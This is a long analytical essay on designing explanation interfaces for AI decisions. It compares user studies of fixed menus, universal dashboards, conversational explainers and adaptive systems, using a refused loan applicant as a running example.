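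The scheme comes from theories of human reasoning, and Jin and colleagues object in *EUCA* that no user study supports its links between goals and explanation types. Still, one of the scheme's claims fits the lender example well. Lim and colleagues knew of no feature attribution that could serve the goal of prediction and control, and the refused applicant's attributions would not tell her how to get the loan.

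### Thirty-two people and a set of cards

The EUCA study gave people the whole range of explanation types at once and recorded which ones they picked for each purpose. Jin and colleagues recruited 32 adults in 2019 through online notice boards and posters in libraries and community centres. The participants were aged 19 to 73, worked in fields from cooking to law, and had no technical knowledge of AI or data science.

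Each participant considered one or more of four tasks: estimating the price of their house, checking their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird recognition tool. The interview lasted about 67 minutes and had two rounds. In the first, before showing any explanations, the researchers named a goal and asked what information the participant would want. In the second, they gave a five-minute tutorial on a set of cards and asked the participant to choose and rank the ones that would serve the goal. Participants could pick as many cards as they liked, alter them, or sketch new ones.

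The cards covered 12 forms of information. Eight were explanations: feature attributions, similar examples, prototypes, counterfactuals, rules, decision trees, a curve showing the effect of one feature, and a chart showing the joint effect of two. The other four gave context by showing the input, the output with its certainty, the model's past performance, and the data behind it. The decision tree also had a second version, drawn as a flow chart.

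The study produced 248 sets of choices across 11 goals. For six of those goals, the table shows the percentage of sets that included each card.

| Card | Judging trust (38 sets) | Detecting bias (20) | Telling similar cases apart (14) | Learning from the AI (14) | Improving one's outcome (22) | Writing a report (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 45 | 60 | 36 | 57 | 50 | 36 |
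| Similar example | 39 | 45 | 29 | 50 | 36 | 36 |
| Prototype | 42 | 50 | 21 | 50 | 27 | 14 |
| Counterfactual | 18 | 10 | 71 | 57 | 82 | 29 |
| Rule | 42 | 20 | 86 | 86 | 14 | 86 |
| Output and certainty | 53 | 30 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Past performance | 53 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Participants' use of counterfactuals and rules varied the most with their goal. They picked a counterfactual in 82% of the sets about improving their own outcome, but in only 18% of those about trust. Rules showed almost the reverse pattern to counterfactuals on two goals, appearing in 86% of sets for writing a report and 14% of those for improving an outcome. A designer who had asked about only one of these two goals would have built the interface around rules if that goal was reports, and left them out if it was improvement.

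Feature attribution was the card that came closest to suiting every goal. It appeared in at least half the sets for 8 of the 11 goals, including 90% of those about the safety of the car, which makes it a sensible default. But it appeared in only 36% of the sets for reports and for telling similar cases apart, so an interface that offered only feature attribution would have missed what most people wanted for those purposes.

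People with the same goal still chose different cards. For judging trust, the output and the model's past performance were the most popular, each appearing in 53% of sets, while none of the explanation cards reached half. People also rarely wanted just one card. Sets averaged about four and a half, which favours an interface with several explanation types over one that assigns a single type to each goal.

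Most of this shift probably occurred within individuals. The 32 participants made 248 sets of choices, almost eight each on average, so people who picked counterfactuals for one goal must often have left them out for another. If the difference between goals had instead come from two groups of people with stable tastes, separate interfaces would serve them well.

However, some of the variation by goal may be variation by task, because the goals were spread unevenly over the tasks. The improvement goal applied only to the house and diabetes tasks, where people had a personal stake, and all the safety choices concerned the car. Participants valued counterfactuals in the house and diabetes tasks as advice about what to change, but in the bird task they valued them for showing how two similar species differ.

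In the interviews, people sometimes wanted no explanation at all. Some stopped looking when the prediction matched their own view, and one said they might "not even waste my time" on further checks. When the prediction surprised them, most wanted to know the reasons, but a few who were sure of their own judgment said they would lose trust in the AI and look no further. How much explanation a person wants can therefore change from one output to the next, and their job title would not predict the change.

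People asked for some things that the cards did not include. To judge safety, they wanted to see unusual cases, such as how the car drove at night or in bad weather, and typical examples did little to show these. One participant thought information was irrelevant and wanted to ride in the car. Others would have judged the AI by outside reviews, official approval or the company's reputation. With counterfactuals, people wanted to exclude features they could not control and set limits on the rest. A menu of explanation types would need controls within each type to meet these requests.

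### Cards that people misread

A card's popularity was a poor guide to how well people understood it. Only seven of the 32 participants clearly understood what a prototype was, and others mistook it for a similar example. Yet the prototype card appeared in 94 of the 248 sets, so some of the people who chose it must have thought it was something else.

Seven participants had trouble reading the decision tree, and four struggled with the chart of two features acting together. Two did not understand the counterfactual and could not distinguish it from a feature attribution, because both cards highlighted features. Some found a certainty figure hard to judge without a range to compare it with. Participants had these problems even though the researchers had explained the cards and checked that people understood them before the ranking began.

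People found the attribution card easy, but even this card led them to assume that the features were independent of one another and caused the outcome. Half the sets for improving an outcome included the card, and participants used its ranking to decide what to work on first, although Lim and colleagues considered attributions unsuitable for that goal.

Most of the people Xuan and colleagues later interviewed misread counterfactuals, so the confusion may be more common than the EUCA interviews suggest. A short tutorial and a participant's comment may not reveal such misreadings.

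The EUCA study has other limits. Each participant attended one session and worked with paper cards about imaginary decisions. Participants said which explanations they would want, but the study didn't test whether those explanations helped them price a house or pass an exam. Paper cards also can't show how much work it takes to find and use an explanation on a screen. The data date from 2019, when only six participants used AI at work or in daily life, for things such as playing music or finding a route. Because the study left out AI experts, it can't show whether one interface would suit them as well as lay users.

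Jin and colleagues reject any direct mapping from users' needs to explanation types, which supports the argument against fixed assignments. But unlike supporters of a universal interface, they propose in *EUCA* that designers treat the cards as building blocks and work out a suitable combination with the users of a particular system. The finished product might contain two or three types that those users helped choose. This is a serious alternative to putting everything on the screen, because the choosing happens when someone is there to notice that a participant has misread a card.

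### From a toolkit to a screen

Software that can produce many types of explanation has existed for years. Lim and Dey built a toolkit that automatically generated answers to their eight questions for several kinds of model. IBM's AI Explainability 360 similarly collects newer methods, so developers can use rules, prototypes or contrasting cases without writing each algorithm from scratch. A toolkit makes a universal interface easier to build, but someone still has to turn its outputs into a screen that a loan applicant can use.

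That step took a lot of work in Laksa. The toolkit could put its answers into simple text templates, but Lim and Dey thought lay users might find these hard to interpret, so they designed a different display for each kind of information. The app showed location as two bubbles on a map, which overlapped if it inferred that the user was at a known place. It showed movement as a drawing of a tilted phone, and the range of pitches in a sound as a pan flute. Lim and Dey also renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and showed fewer features. Many participants still found the explanations too technical, especially the drawings of the phone, which one participant avoided altogether.

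The more recent *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) combines four widely used methods, LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, in one interactive screen. For the refused applicant, such a screen could show two lists of attributions, the rule about low income and missed payments, and several combinations of changes that would get her the loan. The four methods give three types of explanation because LIME and SHAP both produce attributions, and their two lists may disagree.

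The design has nine features. The first three describe the data: the current inputs with their possible ranges, the possible outcomes, and a prototypical set of inputs for each outcome. The fourth answers five kinds of question (certainty, why, why not, what if and when). The fifth lets users switch between these answers, and the sixth is a guide to them. The seventh and eighth let users see an explanation as text, a formal expression, a table or a chart, and switch between these formats. The ninth is a recommended view for each of five audiences, which Speckmann and colleagues took from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

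IXAII therefore keeps a separate view for each audience but lets users choose among them. A user selects the developer's view or the affected person's view, then picks explanations within it. This is a reasonable compromise, because a newcomer gets a manageable starting point and a developer whose mortgage application was rejected can try both views. Speckmann and colleagues want each audience to receive only relevant information, but they also want users to control what they see. These aims conflict if a view hides something, because the designer has again decided in advance what that audience will ask.

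The guide helps users choose an explanation by matching the available methods to the questions they can answer, so a user can start from her question without knowing what SHAP is. In the lender's version, it might use the DiCE results to answer "What should I change?" and the attributions to answer "What counted against me?" A guide like this could have helped the people in the Laksa study who chose "how to" when they needed "why not".

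Much depends on how the menu is worded. Speckmann and colleagues replaced their original names for the question types with more descriptive ones because the originals confused people. Researchers also use the names inconsistently. In IXAII, a "when" explanation shows inputs that would lead to a desired output, which is a counterfactual. In the scheme by Lim and colleagues, "when" calls for an example or a prototype, and counterfactuals come under "how to". If specialists use the same word for different explanations, an applicant will probably struggle to choose the right one from a menu. Letting people ask in their own words would be one way to avoid relying on labels.

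IXAII also leaves out similar examples, though it has prototypes. The EUCA participants picked similar examples in 110 of their 248 sets, more often than any other explanation except feature attribution. An applicant could not use IXAII to find out how the lender had treated someone like her. A universal interface can thus still reflect its designer's decision about which questions matter.

To evaluate the prototype, Speckmann and colleagues interviewed seven people online for one to two hours each. Three were experts with doctorates in information systems and four to eight years' experience with machine learning. The other four were lay users aged 25 to 30 with at most a year's experience. The participants explored the interface, worked through some exercises and commented on it.

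The comments were mostly favourable. One lay user with no previous knowledge answered most of the exercise questions without help. Another said the guide and the new names made the interface very easy to navigate, and a third was pleased that everybody could see the information about the data. The experts were a little more critical. One thought lay users would need more context to understand the interface fully, while two said developers would want more ways to explore the data. Giving lay users more help and giving developers more detail are opposing aims, but a screen with expandable sections could do both.

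Seven interviews are enough to find confusing labels and missing functions, but they can't establish that people do better with four methods than with one, because nobody used a single-method version. IXAII was also tested on easy data, the Iris dataset, a standard teaching example in which the model identifies flowers from the length and width of their petals and sepals. Each flower has only four measurements, so every explanation is short. The interface has a view for people affected by a decision, but misclassifying an iris has no consequences for anyone. Managers, regulators and rejected applicants have yet to try the views meant for them.

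### What other designers have built

IXAII is one of many explanation interfaces, most of which are interactive. For *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) searched three research databases for work published since 2013 that included a user study, and selected 146 papers. They counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. An interactive interface may offer a menu of explanation types or only a slider on a single chart, so the count shows that designers often give users some control, but not that they have adopted universal interfaces.

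Some explanation types appear more often than others. In the review, feature importance appeared 32 times, Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) 27 times, and decision rules 14 times. Cappuccio and colleagues also describe Meyer and Zhu's earlier study of 28 explanation interfaces, which found that designers commonly supported "why" and "what if" questions but offered few tools for "how" questions or for inspecting the inputs. Laksa's users turned to the inputs when they wanted to check on a friend, and questions about inputs are probably the easiest to answer.

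Eighty of the papers present an interface along with design guidelines, and ten more offer only a framework. They often give the same advice, which is to let users explore and filter explanations, combine charts with text, avoid jargon, state how reliable the model is, and reveal detail in stages. Lim and Dey had recommended the last of these in 2011, after their participants asked for less information at first and more when they needed it. Some EUCA participants made similar requests, such as for a plain ranking of features with the exact numbers available on demand. This advice favours a universal interface that keeps many explanation types available but shows very few at first.

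It leaves open which few those should be. Cappuccio and colleagues have turned guidelines into HERMES, a website where designers can filter recommendations by application domain, type of user, AI model, AI task, explanation method and mode of presentation, though they concede that many of the guidelines remain broad or generic. In their example, a team is building an interface for doctors who use a neural network to look for cervical cancer in MRI scans. When the team specifies the domain, user, model and task, HERMES suggests eight explanation methods, including rules, examples, counterfactuals, heatmaps and Shapley values.

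The list is long even though the audience was precisely described and the task was known, which can be read as support for the universal interface. But HERMES draws on what earlier designers have tried, and they may have tried eight methods for doctors without finding out which ones doctors needed. The studies in the review measured trust 33 times and understandability 30 times, but task performance only 14 times. Cappuccio and colleagues have also not yet tested HERMES with designers.

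None of the six filters covers what the user wants the explanation for. A doctor might want to decide whether to trust one scan result, explain it to a patient, or learn to spot the same pattern unaided. HERMES would return the same eight methods each time. In the EUCA study, a change of goal raised the figure for counterfactuals from 18% to 82%.

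## The case for conversation as the single interface

Users of any menu of explanations have to do a little work to match their question to an item. The refused applicant knows that she wants to find out how to get the loan, but not which item will tell her. Many people in the Laksa study chose a roundabout item even though the menu consisted of plain questions. Supporters of conversational explanation would have the software do this matching. The applicant would ask in her own words, the system would choose the explanation type, and she could ask another question if the answer raised one.

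On this view, a conversation has the advantages of the other designs without their drawbacks. An auditor and an applicant can start from the same empty text box, so the bank doesn't have to sort them into audiences, and the box stays the same size however many types of explanation the system offers. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) list 112 questions that users may have about an AI system, including its data and the quality of its results, which is too many for a menu. They propose having a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run the explanation methods and word the results for each kind of user.

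Some people who already work with explanations want to get them through conversation. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used LIME, SHAP or similar methods. Twenty-four of the 26 asked for some kind of dialogue before the interviewers had mentioned it. Many imagined questioning the model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. But only 17 thought the system should decide which explanation to run. That part of the idea matters most to the refused applicant, because she can't ask for a method by name, as the interviewees could after using them for at least six months or so.

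### From Glass-Box to TalkToModel

Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes Glass-Box, an early conversational explainer that answered spoken or typed questions about a loan model trained on German credit data. Visitors to a conference and a research festival picked one of ten fictional applicants and asked why the model had turned that person down. (The 2019 paper on IBM's toolkit is a separate work with the same main title.)

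Glass-Box answered "Why?" with the shortest counterfactual it could find. Users could then rule out features ("Why despite?") or insist on them ("Why given?"). In one example, the applicant learns that she would have got the loan if her income had been above £1,000 instead of £750. She asks what she could change other than her income and type of job, and learns that paying off her two existing loans would have been enough. People in the EUCA interviews wanted this control when they asked to exclude features they couldn't change. Users could also ask whether a decision was fair, and Glass-Box would look for a counterfactual that depended on a protected attribute such as age or gender.

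Sokol and Flach collected informal comments from 17 people, 6 of them AI experts. Many said the constrained answers gave them the information they wanted, unlike the first, default answer. The participants' most common worry was that they could not argue with the device or convince it that a decision was wrong. Sokol and Flach also noticed people applying one applicant's explanation to similar applicants, which the method doesn't justify. Free questioning also creates a security problem, because each counterfactual reveals a threshold in the model, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the model.

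Glass-Box relied on counterfactuals. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that selects from several kinds of explanation. A language model translates each question into a command in a small programming language, with operations such as filtering for a group of people, changing a feature, ranking features or finding counterfactuals. When a user asks which features mattered, the system runs SHAP and several versions of LIME and keeps the most faithful result. To measure faithfulness, it adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the prediction changes. The system then inserts the results into prewritten sentences.

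Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular explanation dashboard, using a model that predicts diabetes. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with at least graduate-level courses in it. Everyone used each interface to answer five questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

| | Health workers | Machine-learning professionals |
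|---|---|---|
| Questions completed: dashboard | 75% | 74% |
| Questions completed: TalkToModel | 86% | 94% |
| Correct, of those completed: dashboard | 66% | 63% |
| Correct, of those completed: TalkToModel | 92% | 100% |
| Found TalkToModel easier | 82% | 85% |
| More likely to use TalkToModel in future | 73% | 54% |

The health workers got about 79% of the questions right with the chat and 49% with the dashboard, counting unfinished questions as failures. The professionals got 94% and 46%. Their training had not helped them navigate the dashboard. Nearly half of both groups' mistakes there came from two questions about the top features for a single patient. The professionals correctly answered every question they completed with the chat, yet only about half expected to prefer it in future. One explained, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself". AI background seems to have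 affected what these people wanted more than what helped them, though 13 professionals are too few to be sure.

This is the best result for conversation so far, but the task suited it because Slack and colleagues supplied the questions, and the software contained a definite answer to each. The study therefore shows that people can look things up faster and more accurately by asking, but not that they would think of the right questions or make better decisions with the answers.

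### One question about the refused loan

*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages, called decompose, delegate and synthesis. Suppose the refused applicant types, "I can't earn more this year. What would get me the loan?"

In the first stage, a language model turns her sentence into a structured record with her question in formal logic, the action she requests, the outcome she is asking about and the type of explanation that fits. Here the record would have her income fixed at 40, approval as the outcome and a counterfactual as the explanation type.

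The second stage uses the Explanation Ontology, a machine-readable catalogue of explanation types and what each one needs, to find software that can produce a counterfactual. According to *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, the catalogue began with nine types and later gained six more. MetaExplainer supports five of them. The Ontology links counterfactuals to DiCE, and other types to SHAP or to software that extracts rules, so a developer can add a method by adding an entry. With income fixed, DiCE could report that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 12, or with a debt ratio of 42 and no missed payments.

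In the third stage, a language model receives these results, the original question and a template for that type of explanation from the Ontology, and writes a reply in ordinary English.

The applicant can't erase her missed payments, so she asks, "What if I got it down to 20?" The system has to interpret "it" as the debt ratio and keep everything else about her the same. TalkToModel does this with commands that look up the last person discussed and the last operation performed. Her new score would be −0.3, a 43% chance of approval, so the lender would still refuse.

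Chari and colleagues tested each stage on questions about diabetes. The first row of the table uses an F1 score, which falls if the system includes wrong items or misses right ones.

| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the question | F1 score for the formal version | 59% |
| Choose the explanation type | Test questions matched to the right type | 27 of 53 |
| Run the explainer | Faithfulness of the SHAP attributions | 0.71 |
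| Run the explainer | Fidelity of the extracted rules | 0.31 |
| Write the answer | Relevance to the question | 66% |
| Write the answer | Faithfulness to the explainer's output | 25% |

The second step is meant to relieve users of the choice, but it went wrong about half the time. It recognised all three questions that called for a counterfactual, so it would probably recognise the applicant's question too. But it recognised only one of the 14 that called for similar cases. If she asked about the colleague on similar pay who had got a loan, she would probably receive some other kind of explanation.

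The last figure is the most worrying. Chari and colleagues describe the written answers as accurate, and their abstract gives the 70% for the explainers but leaves out the 25% for the text. In one of their own examples, the reply is meant to explain why the model predicted diabetes for a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18. It lists two rules: a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes, and a BMI above 37.05 means diabetes. By the first rule, the man should not have diabetes, but the reply calls the rules "a clear guideline" and doesn't mention that they contradict the prediction.

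These tests date from the spring of 2024, and language models have since become much better at the first two steps. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested six newer models, most of them small and fast, on 343 requests about a heart disease classifier. For each request, the model had to choose from twenty functions and fill in the details, or choose none when that was the right response. The best model got 90% of the requests completely right and the worst 72%. The task was narrower than MetaExplainer's, but it is close to what a bank would need.

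Some of the remaining mistakes would be hard for a user to spot. When a request left out the patient's number, two of the models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 with no warning. At the bank, an applicant who forgot to give her reference number could receive a correct explanation of why someone else was refused.

Even a perfect language model would have trouble answering "Why?", because the question doesn't specify which explanation a person needs. Glass-Box would give the applicant a counterfactual and TalkToModel would give her a ranking of features, but she couldn't tell from either system that another answer was possible. A menu at least shows that other explanations exist. A conversational system could do the same by asking whether she wants to know what counted against her or what to change, but it would then be offering her a menu with two options.

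### Chat against dashboards and written guides

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. In the study, 306 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first judged each applicant alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice was right 70% of the time.

One group saw the advice without any explanation. The other groups could consult the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, but each through a different interface: a dashboard, a chat with prepared questions to click on, a similar chat that also steered them towards the features behind their first judgment, or a free conversation with GPT-4.

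| | No explanation | Dashboard | Prepared chat | Chat with steering | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct judgment when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Dropped a wrong judgment when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The first row measures overreliance. Participants who had judged an applicant correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer more often in every group with explanations than in the group without them. This happened most often in the GPT-4 group, and significantly more often there than in the dashboard group. Final accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because explanations also led people to accept good advice. All five groups would have done better by accepting the AI's advice every time. The GPT-4 group spent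 almost three times as long as the group without explanations but made about as many correct decisions.

The results don't support the abstract's claim that chat gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did. Self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats with prepared questions. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than every other group with explanations. However, this measure compares the three features that mattered most to the participant with SHAP's ranking for the model, so somebody who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. The result on overreliance doesn't have this problem.

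He et al. attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have received an explanation think they understand more than they do. Smooth conversation may strengthen the illusion. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a more articulate successor might not reduce the effect.

A more recent experiment also found no benefit from chat. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people with decision-making jobs predict bicycle rentals using a flawed model. The researchers had trained it on too little data, so it made odd mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw the same charts of how each feature affected the prediction. Half could also ask a language model about the charts, while the other half could read a fixed set of questions and answers. The researchers then removed both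 kinds of help, and participants made new predictions and took a test.

The chat group got 50% of the questions about the model right and the other group 47%. On questions about where the model went wrong, the scores were 34% and 31%. The chat group's own predictions were slightly less accurate. None of these differences was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change much, but 42 people are too few to rule out an advantage of ten percentage points in understanding. Kruschel and colleagues also report that participants made only modest use of the help. People can't learn much from a conversation if they don't ask anything, but they can still look at a chart.

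Barbu and colleagues compared chat with a dashboard among people with healthcare backgrounds, using the same model and explanation methods for both. Only five of their ten recruits completed the study properly, so the results are little more than anecdotes. Using the chat, four of the five correctly named the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Using the dashboard, all five named the most important feature for the model as a whole. The dashboard put local and global explanations next to each other, and people read off the wrong one, while the chat answered only about the patient in question. In the TalkToModel study, too, dashboard users had the most trouble with questions about a single patient.

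The chat also confused one participant who, when asked what kind of model had made the predictions, described the language model in the chat instead of the classifier behind it. The dashboard kept the two models visibly apart and let people see local and global information at once. All three participants who gave a follow-up interview wanted a tool that combined the chat and the dashboard, which would make conversation only one part of the interface.

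### Fluent answers and computed ones

That participant's confusion points to a more serious risk. Suppose the refused applicant asks a general chatbot that has her file but can't run the bank's model. It might reply that her debts were too high for her income, which sounds reasonable because she spends 45% of her pay on debt. But the bank's model took twice as much off her score for missed payments as for debt. The chatbot's reply would be based on how lenders usually think, not on what this model computed, and she couldn't tell that from the wording.

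People may well prefer such answers. The favourite robot in the study by Ehsan and colleagues also got its reasons from a separate language model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text from a language model to seven kinds of explanation chart raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. People with less experience of such charts gained more. The increase in trust came through the feeling of understanding, and He and colleagues' results suggest that this feeling is often unreliable.

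The usual reply is that a language model doesn't have to make up the explanation, because it can identify what the user wants, leave the calculation to SHAP or DiCE, and report the result. In MetaExplainer and the GPT-4 chat, the language model rewords the computed result, which is how MetaExplainer produced unfaithful text even though its explainer was fairly faithful. Slack and colleagues instead used prewritten sentences in TalkToModel to keep invented information out of the answers.

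Barbu and colleagues go further by withholding the results from the language model. The model chooses a function and writes a sentence about what it is going to do, then separate software runs the function and displays the numbers in a fixed format. The model therefore can't misreport the numbers. It can still choose the wrong function, but the user can check the function's name, which appears next to the answer. This design also keeps patients' records away from the outside company that runs the model.

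This is a good reply to the objection that a chat may invent explanations, but it is less effective against overreliance, because a faithful explanation can accompany bad advice. The GPT-4 chat in He and colleagues' experiment drew on the same computed explanations as the dashboard, yet its users deferred to the AI when it was wrong more often than dashboard users did. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 distorted the explanations or only made them more persuasive. Fixed wording also can't correct a flaw in the explainer. Of the 26 practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed, 24 wanted the system to state how accurate its explanations were, and neither a chat nor a dashboard can do that unless somebody has measured that accuracy.

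Strict separation also has a drawback. A language model that can't see the answer can't help someone who misreads it. If the applicant took her attribution list as advice about what to fix, a good loan officer would notice and correct her. In a system like the one Barbu and colleagues built, the display is fixed, so nothing would correct her. She could discover the mistake by asking one more question, "What if I had no missed payments?", but she would have to think to ask it.

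## The case for adapting explanations to the individual

Supporters of adaptive explanation want the software to predict what the refused applicant needs before she asks. Suppose she reads her attribution list, then keeps entering fewer missed payments into the bank's "what if" tool, and the result is still a refusal each time. The system could detect that she is changing the wrong factor and show her a counterfactual.

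One argument for adapting explanations to the individual is that averages can hide opposite needs. Imagine that half of a bank's loan officers catch 80% of the model's errors when they see similar examples and 40% when they see feature attributions, while the other half do the reverse. Both types of explanation average 60%, so a designer comparing the averages would conclude that either would do. Giving each officer the right type would raise the figure to 80%. Designing a separate interface for each job would not achieve this, because the officers all have the same job.

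The other argument is that people are poor judges of what will help them. Many Laksa users took a slow route to an answer when a faster one was available, and participants in the EUCA study chose prototype cards without understanding what a prototype was. Software that tracks each person's mistakes might choose better explanations than they would.

### How a system learns one person's preferences

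An adaptive system first collects information about the user, either from a questionnaire about their traits or from a record of their choices, ratings and mistakes. It fits a model of the user to this information and uses the model to select, reorder or reword an explanation. It then observes how the user responds and updates the model.

Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, work this out in detail for rules. Their method starts by finding if-then rules that match a complex model's decisions. Dozens of rules may apply to one case, and the system has to learn which of them this user would like to see. Two rules that always hold for the invented lender cover the refused applicant:

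- If income is 40 or less and the debt ratio is at least 45, refuse.
- If income is 40 or less, the debt ratio is at least 15 and there are at least two missed payments, refuse.

The system gives each rule a score that depends on the user's priorities:

score = weights of the features in the rule + a × support + b × confirmation − c × (number of conditions ÷ maximum number)

Support is the share of all past cases that the rule covers and classifies correctly. Confirmation measures how much more common the rule's conditions are among refused applicants than among approved ones. The last term penalises long rules. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

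People find it hard to state such weights directly, so the system asks them to rank a few rules and infers the weights from the ranking. Suppose the applicant prefers the first rule above. Both rules mention income and debt, so those weights cancel out. If we leave aside support and confirmation, the second rule gains the weight for missed payments but loses a further third of c, because it has three conditions instead of two. Her choice therefore implies that she gives missed payments a weight of less than a third of c. Each further comparison adds another such inequality.

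Many sets of weights usually satisfy all the inequalities. Greco and colleagues try both taking the set that separates the ranked rules by the widest margin and averaging 10,000 sets drawn at random. The system then scores all the rules that apply to the case and shows the user the highest-scoring ones. If she doesn't like them, she can rank more rules.

In their worked example, an artificial user with hidden weights ranks 10 of the 15 rules that explain why a model classified a tumour as benign. The system's top three included two rules that the user had not ranked, and both were also in the top three according to the hidden weights. The two full rankings differ only in three swaps between neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. (The paper's own figure, 0.41, doesn't match the rankings it prints.)

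The system was less successful at working out why the user liked those rules. The artificial user's preferences depended on support and hardly at all on confirmation, but the fitted weights showed the opposite. The mistake did little harm because the two measures tend to rise and fall together, but it could lead to bad choices when they don't.

Greco and colleagues also ran larger tests on data about bank customers, telephone customers and people with home-equity loans. They suggest that ranking between 7 and 12 rules is a good compromise between accuracy and effort. However, all the users were simulated, and their preferences followed the same formula the system was trying to fit. Real people may care about something the formula leaves out, or change their minds halfway through. The refused applicant would also have to rank at least seven rules to receive a better rule, although she wanted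 a counterfactual. Greco and colleagues have yet to extend the method to counterfactuals and prototypes, or to try it on people.

### Learning from mistakes as well as preferences

A system that learns only which explanations people like will keep giving them those explanations even if they are misleading. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied this problem with a simulated self-driving car.

In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) asked 17 people to direct a car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a heatmap of the view ahead or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers had told participants to watch for this.

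On average, people liked sentences best and decision trees least. But a fifth of them preferred trees to heatmaps, and more than a quarter did at least as well with another type of explanation as with sentences. Several people performed worst with the explanation they liked best.

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that personalisation is crucial, but these results don't support a claim that strong. Each participant completed only three tasks with each type of explanation, so a few would probably have done best with trees or heatmaps by luck. To establish that people differ in a lasting way, the researchers would need to test the same participants again and find the same pattern.

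*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with the same design and 30 participants, who may include the original 17. Again, people preferred sentences, and they followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with heatmaps. Decision trees took the longest to read, but people who used them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. People's preferred type of explanation did not predict which type they performed best with.

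Silva and colleagues then built a system that takes account of both. After each junction, it asks whether the driver would like to see that type of explanation again, and it records whether the driver took the best route. From the answers it calculates a set of probabilities for choosing the next explanation, which favours types the driver has rarely rejected. From the wrong turns it calculates a second set, which favours types that have rarely led to mistakes. It combines the two as follows:

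probability of showing a type = λ × (probability based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (probability based on performance)

λ depends on how likely the driver is to go wrong at this junction. A neural network predicts this from the positions of the car, the goal and the nearest roadblock, and from what it has learned about the driver. If the network gives an 80% probability that the driver will choose correctly, λ is 0.8 and preference counts more than performance. If it gives an 80% probability to a particular wrong turn, λ is 0.2. For a driver who likes heatmaps but misreads them, the preference-based probability of showing one might be 0.6 and the performance-based probability 0.1. The system would then show a heatmap half the time at an easy junction (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5) and a fifth of the time at a risky one.

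Another 60 people tried this balanced system and one alternative each.

| Alternative to the balanced system | People | Following wrong advice | What people liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | Less with balanced | More approval for preference only during the drive |
| Random choice | 12 | Less with balanced | Balanced preferred afterwards |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
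| Sentences for everyone | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first row shows the risk of simply giving people what they ask for. Drivers approved of more explanations when the system followed their preferences, but they also accepted more bad advice and took longer routes. Their opinions afterwards leaned towards the balanced system, but the difference was not significant. Silva and colleagues suggest that people care less about getting their preferred explanation when they are making progress.

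The last row is a problem for supporters of adaptation because the elaborate system did not measurably improve on giving everyone a sentence, though twelve people are too few to show that two systems perform equally well. Silva and colleagues reply that designers in a new field won't know which type of explanation is best, and that an adaptive system would save them from running a study to find out. But they trained their own network partly on data from the study of 30 people, so they still needed a study themselves.

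The method also requires the right answer to be available to the system. The simulator could calculate the best turn instantly, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. The bank could perhaps observe its loan officers on old applications with known outcomes, then apply what it learns to new ones.

### Students who ignore explanations

Adaptation can also change when an explanation appears and how insistently the system presents it, while the content stays the same. Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has tested this with software that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which every value must meet a set of restrictions. The software tracks how students work and offers hints when it predicts that they are learning too little, such as advice to reset the problem less often.

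*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of software that gives students hints. The researchers added six pages explaining why a student had received a hint and how the software had chosen it. Of the 72 students recruited, 25 did well enough to receive no hints. Of the other 47, 30 could open the explanations and 17 used a version without them. An eye tracker recorded how long students looked at each page. Among the 24 who opened the explanations, viewing time per hint ranged from under a second to 140 seconds.

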